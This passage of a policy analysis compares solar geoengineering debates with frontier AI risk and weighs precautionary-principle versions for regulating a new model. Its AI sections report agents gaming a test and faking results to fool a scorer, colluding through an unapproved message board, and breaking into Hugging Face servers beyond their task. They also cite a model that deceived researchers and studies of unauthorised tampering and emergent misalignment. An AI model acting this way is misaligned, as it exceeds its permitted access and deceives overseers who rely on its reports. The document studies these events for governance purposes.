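These figures are highly uncertain, and the comparison assumes a smooth, well-run programme. It excludes deaths from altered rainfall, failed harvests, termination shock and war, as well as many harms from warming that the cooling might reduce, such as floods. The result therefore does not account for the two political objections, which are among the strongest objections to solar geoengineering.

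A rough calculation shows how much they could matter. The net benefit is about 370,000 lives a year, or 11 million over thirty years. The expected deaths from a war that killed 100 million people would cancel that benefit if the programme had about an 11% chance of causing it. For a catastrophe that killed a billion people, the threshold would be about 1%. Nobody has frequency data for wars over solar geoengineering, so experts could disagree about whether the true chance is above or below these thresholds. A fair calculation would also have to subtract any wars that the cooling prevented, since warming might cause wars too.

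The study is good evidence that air pollution and ozone loss alone are not enough reason to reject solar geoengineering, but it cannot show that deployment would be safer overall.

### Would research weaken emission cuts?

Many critics fear that the prospect of a cheap way to cool the planet would weaken the effort to stop burning fossil fuels. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and each 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45°C of warming. If hopes for geoengineering delayed emission cuts by ten years, the additional 400 billion tonnes would therefore add about 0.18°C. This warming would last for centuries, and nothing would offset it if the technology never worked.

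Experiments with members of the public have generally not found this effect. In a study of more than 650 people in Germany, Christine Merk and colleagues told some participants about aerosol injection and then gave participants the chance to pay for emission reductions. Those who had been told about it paid somewhat more on average than those who had not. One explanation is that the idea made climate change seem more alarming.

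Talbot Andrews, Andrew Delton and Reuben Kline had people play a game in which a group tried to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player, acting as the policymaker, could use geoengineering, and the others could contribute to emission cuts. The others kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to stop and so avoided geoengineering, even though everyone would have done better with it.

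These results are evidence against a strong effect on ordinary people, but critics worry mainly about governments and fossil fuel companies, which have more to gain from delay. Carbon removal may be a closer comparison. Lazard notes that many countries include it in their net-zero plans, although its use is still small compared with the amounts needed to stay near 1.5°C. Governments are clearly willing to rely on a future technology in their plans, but they might not have cut emissions faster without it.

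### Does research lead to deployment?

The non-use campaign also argues that research encourages further research, because laboratories, funders and patent holders acquire an interest in continuing it and each experiment makes the next one seem more normal. UNEP's working paper contains a similar warning that research could narrow future choices.

The history so far does not show an unstoppable move from research to deployment, but it is weak evidence about the future. Modern research grew quickly after 2006, when Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, argued that scientists should study aerosol injection. Twenty years later, nobody has deployed it at scale, and opponents have stopped several experiments. If each year counts as a trial, the 95% upper bound on the yearly chance of deployment is still about 14%. The evidence is weaker still because the field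 had little money for most of that time.

Even if countries avoid research, someone could still deploy the technology, because the basic method is public and the Pinatubo eruption showed that it cools the planet. Governments that oppose deployment may still want their own experts in case another country goes ahead. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)* (2026) reports that NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, has set up a working group to study the risks and develop rules.

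The momentum argument applies more strongly to companies. A university team can publish a finding that its particle is dangerous and still count the work as a success. Investors in a company that makes the particle would probably lose their money after such a finding, because they earn a return only if somebody eventually pays to use it.

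## Frontier AI: what evidence exists and how the case differs

Companies already sell frontier AI to a mass market, whereas nobody has yet cooled the planet on purpose, and some of AI's harms leave a record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, treats crime and fraud with AI as an established risk, according to AI Governance Tracker's summary of the same name. Models also make errors in work that people rely on. Many victims never report what happened, but investigators can count the cases they know of and see whether the number is rising.

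Two of the most feared harms have no such record. One is loss of control, in which nobody can stop or correct AI systems that act against the wishes of the people responsible for them. The other is a mass-casualty attack in which someone uses AI to make a weapon, such as a new pathogen, or to disable systems that keep people alive.

An AI-assisted attack is only partly unprecedented. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground, so analysts have a few past attacks to start from. But they cannot measure how much AI adds to the chance that an attack succeeds, and they have no past cases of loss of control over AI.

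The years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about how likely either harm is. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made this technology popular, came out in November 2022. If each of the four years since then counts as a trial, the 95% upper bound on the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 53%. The bound holds only if the models of 2026 are no more dangerous than the far less capable models of 2022. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe rest on judgement. The evidence that can be collected comes from incidents, tests of what models can do, and experiments on how they behave.

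### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) through a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proved it had succeeded. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they could all install software from the same internal store. On 8 July one agent started using the store as a message board.

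METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI to reconstruct what followed. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way, so they looked for ways to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

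On 10 July an agent found working login details exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents hoped to find clues there about the scorer. By the next afternoon they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the results to help the other agents, and some gave up their own chance of passing for the group.

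Loss of control would probably involve agents escaping their restrictions and cooperating on something their operators had not allowed, and both happened in the July attack. But the agents' actions seemed aimed at a better test score, and their activity dropped once many of their runs ended on 12 July. Hugging Face cut off their access the next day. A catastrophe would require agents that kept going after people tried to stop them, and the July attack is not enough to estimate how likely that is. METR's agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

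The 1,200 agents worked on the same test, read the same message board and recruited one another, so statistically they are closer to a single event, like the three meltdowns at Fukushima. Dividing 700 by 1,200 therefore doesn't show that 58% of agents will attack a company if they get the chance. Calculating a rate would also require the number of similar test runs that ended without an attack.

The incident was not isolated. OpenAI said that agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. A record of minor escapes from control is therefore starting to accumulate. One has to understand the mechanism to know how close these escapes came to something worse, as with the eroded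 seals on the space shuttle.

### What models can do in tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get all the way through a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in.

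AISI reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved the UK's hardest cyber test. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

These results are frequency data. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be less than 5%, since 0.78^12 ≈ 0.05. But this rate applies only to that network under the test conditions. AISI had turned off the model's safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

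Breaking into a company's network also doesn't necessarily lead to large numbers of deaths. To turn the 78% into a probability of catastrophe, an analyst would need the probabilities that someone tries, gets past the safeguards, chooses a target whose failure would be deadly, and beats its defenders. Nobody has measured these. The test is stronger evidence of how quickly a reassuring result can go out of date, because the results on the hard network came only eight months after the first success on the easy one.

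The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind used to work with viruses. Those with access to AI models from mid-2025 did not complete significantly more of the tasks, although they made slightly more progress. Another study found that, on tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Researchers have used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the genomes worked. No published study reports a successful laboratory test of an AI-designed human pathogen.

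The trial suggests that a lack of practical skill still limited beginners in 2025, but Chan and colleagues cite critics who think researchers overstate this barrier. The models in the trial are now more than a year old. A trained team might also gain from AI in ways that a study of novices cannot detect. A decisive trial would require people to make a real weapon, so nobody can run one.

### How models behave

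A model's ability is dangerous only if someone misuses it or the model uses it without permission. To study unauthorised use, AISI placed models in simulations where they could tamper with software that other people would install. GPT-6 Astra tampered without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models. Simulations give a fairer comparison than a list of real incidents because researchers can repeat them with different models. The rate of tampering depends on how researchers built the scenario, so it can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use.

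An older experiment shows that misbehaviour can arise without anyone intending it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the user in the training examples asked for the same flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) take the finding as a sign that AI failures may be linked. If thousands of companies rely on one model, a fault in it could affect them all at once. The experiment tested only the model's text answers, not whether it would or could act on them.

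Companies run such tests on their own models before release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

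Tests can therefore find serious faults in time, and a company sometimes gives up a product because of them. But the reported faults were far less serious than a catastrophe, and catching one faulty model does not show how many others the tests miss. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains that AI develops faster than evidence about its risks. Governments that act early may adopt rules that do not work or that block useful products. If they wait for better evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

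Kolt and colleagues argue that waiting has another drawback, because a measure can lose its effect while the evidence for it improves. They compare AI with an epidemic, in which closing borders helps most before anyone knows how bad the disease will be. The comparison fits harms that spread quickly, such as those from a dangerous model that people can copy, better than harms that build up slowly, which give a government time to correct its policy. Early rules can also be hard to loosen, as researchers who wanted to work with primate DNA found in 1977.

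In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more evidence to delay regulation. Their first aim is regulation that produces evidence, and they list 15 goals for it, such as registering models, requiring independent risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers.

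Bommasani and colleagues defend evidence-based policy in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), but they want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers, rather than simply wait. The two groups therefore agree on much of what to do first. The harder question between them is how far a government should restrict AI while there is still little evidence of a severe harm.

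Casper and colleagues make a good case for rules that gather information, which impose a relatively small burden and are useful whether or not the danger is real. Halting a model imposes a much larger burden, so it needs an argument about the danger itself. The comparison with tobacco is imperfect. By the mid-1960s researchers had compared death rates among large numbers of smokers and non-smokers, so the industry was disputing existing frequency data. For a catastrophe that has never happened, such data will not exist until it is too late, so it is unreasonable to insist on them. But their absence also means that a sceptic about AI catastrophe, unlike the tobacco industry, is not disputing an established count of deaths.

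### Who can stop a model

In most countries the decision still belongs mainly to the developer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that company policies share, including promises to halt development if a model gains dangerous abilities before the company has suitable protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Companies do pause voluntarily, but they can also decide when to resume. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training and evaluation after the Hugging Face attack.

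The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the expert review. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, fine its developer and, if necessary, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It cannot stop the developer from training or selling the model elsewhere.

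The act defines systemic risk in terms of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm, which works as a plausibility threshold. Kolt and colleagues object that this definition largely ignores harms that spread unpredictably between connected systems. But the threshold does not require a past catastrophe. After July 2026, it would be hard to argue that no one could foresee agents escaping from a test.

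The United States relies more on voluntary commitments. Several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These commitments do not give the government legal power to block a model. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to get the state's approval before releasing a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice.

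Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The third is Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act.

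### Comparison with the earlier hazards

| | Colliders | Reactors | Recombinant DNA | Mirror life | Enhanced viruses | Solar geoengineering | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural analogue | Cosmic rays | None used | Gene exchange between bacteria | None known | Natural pandemics | Volcanic eruptions | None close |
| Tested theory | Strong, with gaps | Good for parts, incomplete for whole plants | Little at first, more after experiments | Partial | Partial | Good for average cooling, weak for regional rain | None that reliably predicts behaviour |
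| Number of actors | Very few | Licensed plant operators | Many laboratories | Nobody able yet | Some specialist laboratories | Many governments could afford it | A few leaders, others months behind |
| Reversibility of harm | None | Contamination can last decades | Doubtful if an organism spread | Probably none | Poor once a virus spreads | Cooling fades, but a sudden stop is dangerous | Companies can switch off hosted models but not recall published ones |
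| Benefits forgone by a halt | Knowledge | Electricity | Research and later medicines | Mostly knowledge | Disputed | Possibly many lives | Large, with products already in use |
| Independence of assessors | Low | Agency study, then a mixed review group | Low at first, with lay members later | Mixed; many gave up their own research goal | Rival scientists and a paid consultancy | No agreed assessor | Developers, plus outsiders on agreed terms |
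| Warning incidents | None | Browns Ferry fire, then meltdowns | None harmful | None | Laboratory infections and small outbreaks | None | Many, including July 2026 |

Frontier AI is harder to assess than the collider case because equivalent events have not already occurred billions of times in nature, and engineers have no theory for predicting what a new model will do. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that there is no stable scientific consensus and find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. This supports Jackson and colleagues' doubts about building an estimate of AI risk from parts.

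AI has more warning incidents than most of the other cases, and researchers can repeat some of the behaviour safely in simulations. But an AI agent, unlike a valve being tested by an engineer, can interfere with the evidence. About 7% of the agent transcripts that METR examined contained faked results. These were small attempts to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but analysts who rely on a model's records still need a way to check that the records are genuine.

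The number of actors limits what a halt can achieve. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a model, and nobody can recall copies once people have downloaded them. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that these models trailed the best closed models by four to five months on a set of hacking tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. AISI, which ran the tests, warned that the result does not predict how soon open models will match the most recent advances. If the gap persists, halting one company without its competitors would cause a delay of months rather than years.

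Outside assessors have gained access, but on terms they must negotiate with the companies. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. METR also said that it made some judgement calls so as not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* on the forum LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted access like that of American transport accident investigators. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced longer-term access for four outside organisations, with rules on conflicts of interest.

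A halt would be harder in AI than it was for the biologists, because AI companies would lose sales and their customers would lose tools they use every day. The public could also miss out on medical or scientific benefits.

### The choice

OpenAI has already faced a version of the decision that a government may have to make. While preparing GPT-6 Astra, it wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its own policy. By 1 September it had concluded that the model did reach that level, according to its *Path to Astra*. The company's own leaders decided to release the model, and it came out that month with stronger safeguards.

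Suppose instead that a government has the legal power to decide. A developer plans a model more capable than any before it. Earlier models from the same company have hacked well-defended test networks and sometimes exceeded their instructions. Tests have not shown that the new model could cause a catastrophe, but they cannot rule it out, and experts disagree widely about the probability. The model would probably bring large benefits, and competitors are a few months behind. Because the Hugging Face attack happened during testing, the decision has to cover training and testing as well as release. The government has three options:

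1. **Permit the model.** The developer trains, tests and releases it under existing law and chooses its own safeguards.
2. **Permit it under conditions with triggers.** The government requires measures such as outside testing, secure test environments and limited access at first. It also agrees triggers in advance, meaning observations that make the rules stricter or looser. An escape from a test environment might suspend the work, for example, while a period of successful independent tests might allow wider access.
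3. **Halt it.** The developer may not train or release the model until it meets stated conditions, such as a safety case that independent reviewers accept.

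## The precautionary principle and what it recommends for frontier AI

A government facing the three-option choice over a new frontier model has no reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Most versions of the precautionary principle do not require one, but some versions would halt the model while others would let it go ahead under conditions.

### Harm, evidence and response

Any version of the principle has to specify how serious a harm must be, how much evidence of it is enough, and what to do in response. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a template by the economist Alan Randall: given evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T, use a remedy more potent than R. The principle is stricter when E and T are lower and R is higher.

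Governments adopted the best-known mild version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on a stricter one at the Wingspread conference. Taleb, Read and colleagues' *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) requires near-certainty of safety, but only where the possible harm is extreme.

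| Version | Harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not treat uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions, and put the burden of proof on the activity's supporters |
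| Taleb and colleagues | Irreversible ruin on a very large scale | A suspected risk | Do not go ahead without near-certainty of safety |

Versions of the precautionary principle also differ in legal force. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) distinguishes versions that permit a government to act from those that require it to act or shift the burden of proof. European Union judges have used the permissive kind to uphold restrictions when studies of a hazard were inconclusive. They have also ruled that authorities must act once they learn of serious scientific information about a possible health risk from a fairly new product. A 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic shifted the burden of proof by requiring states that wanted to keep the option of dumping radioactive waste at sea to report studies showing that it would do no harm.

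A regulator can shift the burden of proof to companies without demanding absolute proof of safety. Shifting the burden also gives companies a reason to study whether their products are safe. They may prefer not to know about the risks when a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise.

### When to plan for the worst

Maximin is the usual way to turn strict precaution into a decision rule, but it is too cautious for general use. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is better, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

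The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable when four conditions hold:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

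The choice above would meet these conditions if, for example, 5 meant starving, 6 meant having enough to eat, and the person had little use for anything more. Gardiner's own everyday example is buying insurance.

The condition about gains is the most demanding. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Aldred interprets it as covering outcomes so bad that no gain could make up for them. Someone who sees human extinction that way can apply maximin to extinction and still take ordinary risks. But the condition itself is no reason for anyone else to adopt that view.

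### A small risk taken many times

Taleb and colleagues defend strict precaution with an argument about repetition. A gambler who keeps betting his whole fortune may win many times, but he only has to lose once. If each exposure has an independent probability p of causing ruin, the chance of ruin within n exposures is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a risk of 1 in 10,000 per exposure, this gives:

| Exposures | Chance of ruin |
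|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

Suppose developers train 50 frontier models a year for 20 years, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. A regulator who considered the models one at a time might approve them all, yet the total risk would be 9.5%. To keep the total below 1%, the regulator would have to hold each model to about 1 in 100,000. These figures are invented, but the example shows why a regulator should limit the total risk from the whole series.

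Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable. That follows only if the risk per exposure does not shrink fast enough over time. If the first exposure carried a 0.01% risk and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the total could never exceed 0.02%, however many there were. Safety research might reduce the risk from each new frontier model, or growing capabilities might increase it.

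Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is an infinite loss because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. The same argument would count against a ban on AI, which might also have some tiny chance of leading to ruin, for instance by depriving people of help against a natural pandemic. Both options would then have an infinite expected loss, and the calculation could not rank them. Taleb and colleagues avoid part of this problem by treating some natural risks as having practically zero probability, but that requires a judgement about how small a probability can be ignored.

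The argument applies only to irreversible harm that spreads through whole systems. Taleb and colleagues would severely restrict genetically modified crops, but consider the harm from nuclear power more limited and better understood. By their criteria, a break-in at one company would require ordinary risk management, while permanent loss of control over AI would require precaution.

### Does precaution forbid every option?

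In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including precaution. The principle requires governments to restrict anything that might endanger health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence, and restrictions can create such dangers too. A ban on a frontier model, for example, might delay a cure or let a less careful developer take the lead.

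Defenders reply that few people hold the version he attacks. Most versions apply only to severe harm, and the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel builds this reply into his version by requiring proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the principle must not also advise against the precaution it recommends. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test. To apply the principle, a decision-maker sets a safety target and then looks for the lowest standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice.

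Sunstein also called mild versions of the principle trivial, because everyone already accepts that action does not require absolute proof. The history of asbestos suggests otherwise. Regulators disregarded the danger for years because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and a rule against that excuse would have made a difference.

Druzin and colleagues point out that critics of AI regulation cite his work, although he accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

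### Peterson's incoherence result

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson claimed to have proved that every serious version of the principle conflicts with rational choice. Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, explains the result for a rule that compares the chances of a fatal outcome. If one act is more likely to be fatal than another, and the fatal outcomes are equally bad, the rule is to prefer the other act. This is incompatible with the following assumptions taken together:

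- A rational person can rank all the options, with no gaps or circles in the ranking.
- A rational person prefers an option that does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some.
- Moving probability from a bad outcome to a good one can only make an option more desirable.

A painful disease might have two treatments. One has a 1% chance of killing the patient and otherwise brings slight relief, while the other has a 1.001% chance of killing the patient and otherwise brings a complete cure. The rule recommends the first because its chance of death is lower. According to Sprenger, the rule conflicts with most theories of rational choice because it doesn't let a much better chance of a good outcome make up for a tiny increase in the chance of death.

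Defenders of the principle reject the assumption of a complete ranking. Randall objects that Peterson assumes ideal conditions, in which people can list every outcome, rank them all and judge at least their relative likelihood, which they often cannot do under deep uncertainty. If someone has no idea how many cured diseases would make up for a small chance of extinction, their ranking has a gap and Peterson's proof does not apply to them. Sprenger keeps the assumption of a complete ranking for ideally rational people but concedes that it may be unrealistic for real people.

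This defense of the principle works only where such gaps exist. For the two treatments, the probabilities are known and the outcomes are easy to compare, so Peterson is right that a rule that ignores the benefits gives bad advice.

### Which dangers are realistic enough

Without a plausibility threshold, anyone could block anything by describing a terrible enough consequence. For instance, some people fear that 5G phone masts will cause mass illness. That harm would be enormous, but no credible scientific mechanism supports it, so precaution should not apply. A scenario's severity should reduce the amount of further evidence needed only after the scenario has passed the threshold, because otherwise a sufficiently frightening story would always pass.

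The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging a scenario's plausibility by criteria such as whether it is coherent, explains the evidence and resembles known cases. A scenario can meet these criteria even if it is very unlikely. In a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea used a similar standard, "plausible indications of potential risks".

Druzin and colleagues argue that expert alarm about AI is enough to meet the legal threshold. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. An industry group opposing a Californian safety bill dismissed such threats as "speculative fiction".

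An observed mechanism is stronger evidence than expert opinion, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provided some evidence of that kind. Another escape like it is clearly a realistic danger. The attack is weaker evidence for agents that keep going after people try to stop them, but that more serious scenario shares several steps with such an escape, so it would be hard to call it fanciful. Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips is a thought experiment about badly chosen goals, and regulators should not treat it as a forecast.

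A regulator also needs a standard for deciding when a hazard is small enough to ignore. Sprenger suggests that several models built in different ways should all show that it is negligible. For frontier AI, this would mean not relying on a single type of test, particularly one designed by the developer.

### Weighing the best case as well

Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, proposes giving some weight to the best outcomes as well as the worst. If H_W is the harm in the worst plausible case and H_B the harm in the best, the cost of doing nothing is:

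α × H_W + (1 − α) × H_B

The weight α runs from 0 for complete optimism to 1 for complete pessimism, where the rule becomes maximin. Farber applies the formula to climate change. With α = 0.5, a worst case of $1 trillion and a best case of no harm, it would be worth spending $500 billion to avoid the risk. With a very optimistic α of 0.01, a worst case of $1,000 trillion and a best case in which warming brings a benefit of $1 trillion, the weighted cost is still 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1, or about $9 trillion.

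The formula also applies to the invented regulator from the start of this topic, who chose between proceeding, safeguards and a ban. The next table uses α = 0.5, first with the original payoffs and then with benefits a hundred times larger and the same harms.

| Option | Original benefits | Benefits 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −4,950 | 0 |
| Proceed with safeguards | −965 | 2,500 |
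| Ban | 0 | 0 |

The regulator bans the activity if its benefits are modest and requires safeguards if they are very large. In the second case, safeguards remain the best option for any α between about 27% and 78%. Farber reaches a similar conclusion about nanotechnology, which he thought could bring extraordinary benefits as well as serious harm. He would let research continue, study the health risks, and restrict uses that expose the public until more is known.

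The rule lets officials discuss α openly as a choice about how cautious to be. But with only two outcomes, α has the same effect as a probability. A regulator who sets it at 0.5 acts as if the catastrophe were as likely as not. Officials who cannot agree on a probability may find it just as hard to agree on α.

### A halt or conditions

Under a strict version of the principle, the developer bears the burden of proving that the new frontier model will not cause a catastrophe. Existing tests cannot prove this, so a government that applies the principle would halt the model. Maximin leads to the same decision if a catastrophe is possible under both of the other options and the worst result of a halt is the loss of the model's benefits.

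A company that halts has competitors only a few months behind. If they carry on, a catastrophe remains possible, and maximin no longer clearly favours the halt. Strict precaution therefore gives stronger support to a halt that binds all the leading developers than to one that binds a single company.

Gardiner's conditions are only partly met. Nobody has reliable probabilities, and at least some of the feared outcomes are realistic. But many people care a great deal about the benefits a better model could bring, especially if they have a disease it might help cure. A supporter of the halt can answer that existing models would remain available, or that no benefit could make up for a permanent loss of control.

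Steel's proportionate version gives a different recommendation. Suppose the safety target is that people can always stop the model's agents and that nobody can use the model to kill large numbers of people. The government might begin with a very low standard of evidence and act against any catastrophe it cannot rule out. That standard would support a halt. But the government also cannot rule out that a halt would let a reckless competitor take the lead and cause a catastrophe, so the same standard would advise against the halt and fail the consistency test.

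The government could raise the standard and require evidence that a mechanism has already operated in practice. The July attack is such evidence for poorly contained testing, while the reckless competitor is still conjecture. Efficiency then means choosing the least costly measures that meet the target. Isolated test environments, outside monitoring and limited early access cost much less than a halt, so the government permits the model under these conditions.

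This conclusion holds only if the conditions work. If outside testers found that the agents could defeat the monitoring, the conditions would no longer meet the safety target, and the same principle would support a halt. Much of the disagreement between supporters of a halt and supporters of conditions is therefore about whether today's safeguards can contain the next model.

Randall argues that a remedy needs less evidence to justify it if it is likely to produce more evidence about the threat. This is another reason to start with conditions such as outside testing, which produces that evidence directly. A halt produces it only if researchers use the time to study the danger.

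Anthropic followed a proportionate rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model could give serious help to people trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could not rule this out. It therefore activated its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which included filters against such help and better protection against theft of the model's weights. This low standard of evidence was workable because unnecessary safeguards would do relatively little harm. If the rule had required Anthropic to halt the release, the same standard would have kept the model off the market. Anthropic set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself, so the decision depended on an interested party.

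### Does international law already require precaution?

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They consider precaution a general principle of international law that has spread from the environment to public health and dangerous technologies. They connect it with the right to life, which obliges states to protect people from threats by private companies as well as by the state. This connection matters in practice because human rights courts can hear complaints, whereas no court has a general power to enforce precaution.

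Some case law supports advocates of the precautionary principle. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights referred to the principle when it found that Romania had failed to assess industrial risks properly and to inform the public. But a World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof in a dispute over pulp mills. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst believes that, in general international law, the principle covers only the environment.

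The case for a duty to investigate the risk and take reasonable measures is therefore stronger than for a duty to halt development. Druzin and colleagues want developers to prove their products are safe before selling them, but they admit that a general reversal of the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support. The Rio Declaration also refers to "cost-effective" measures, a description that fits conditions on development better than a halt.

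### Calls for a prohibition and for red lines

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, demanded a much stricter rule. The statement in its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supports the project. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans and names the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. The institute has since counted more than 71,000 signatures.

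The proposed moratorium puts the burden of proof on developers. Like the 2010 text on geoengineering, it does not appoint anyone to decide when scientists have reached a consensus. Researchers might also struggle to show that they can control a superintelligent system without building something close to one. The ban would apply to the government's choice only if the new model counted as superintelligence or as a step in developing it, and the statement does not define where that development begins.

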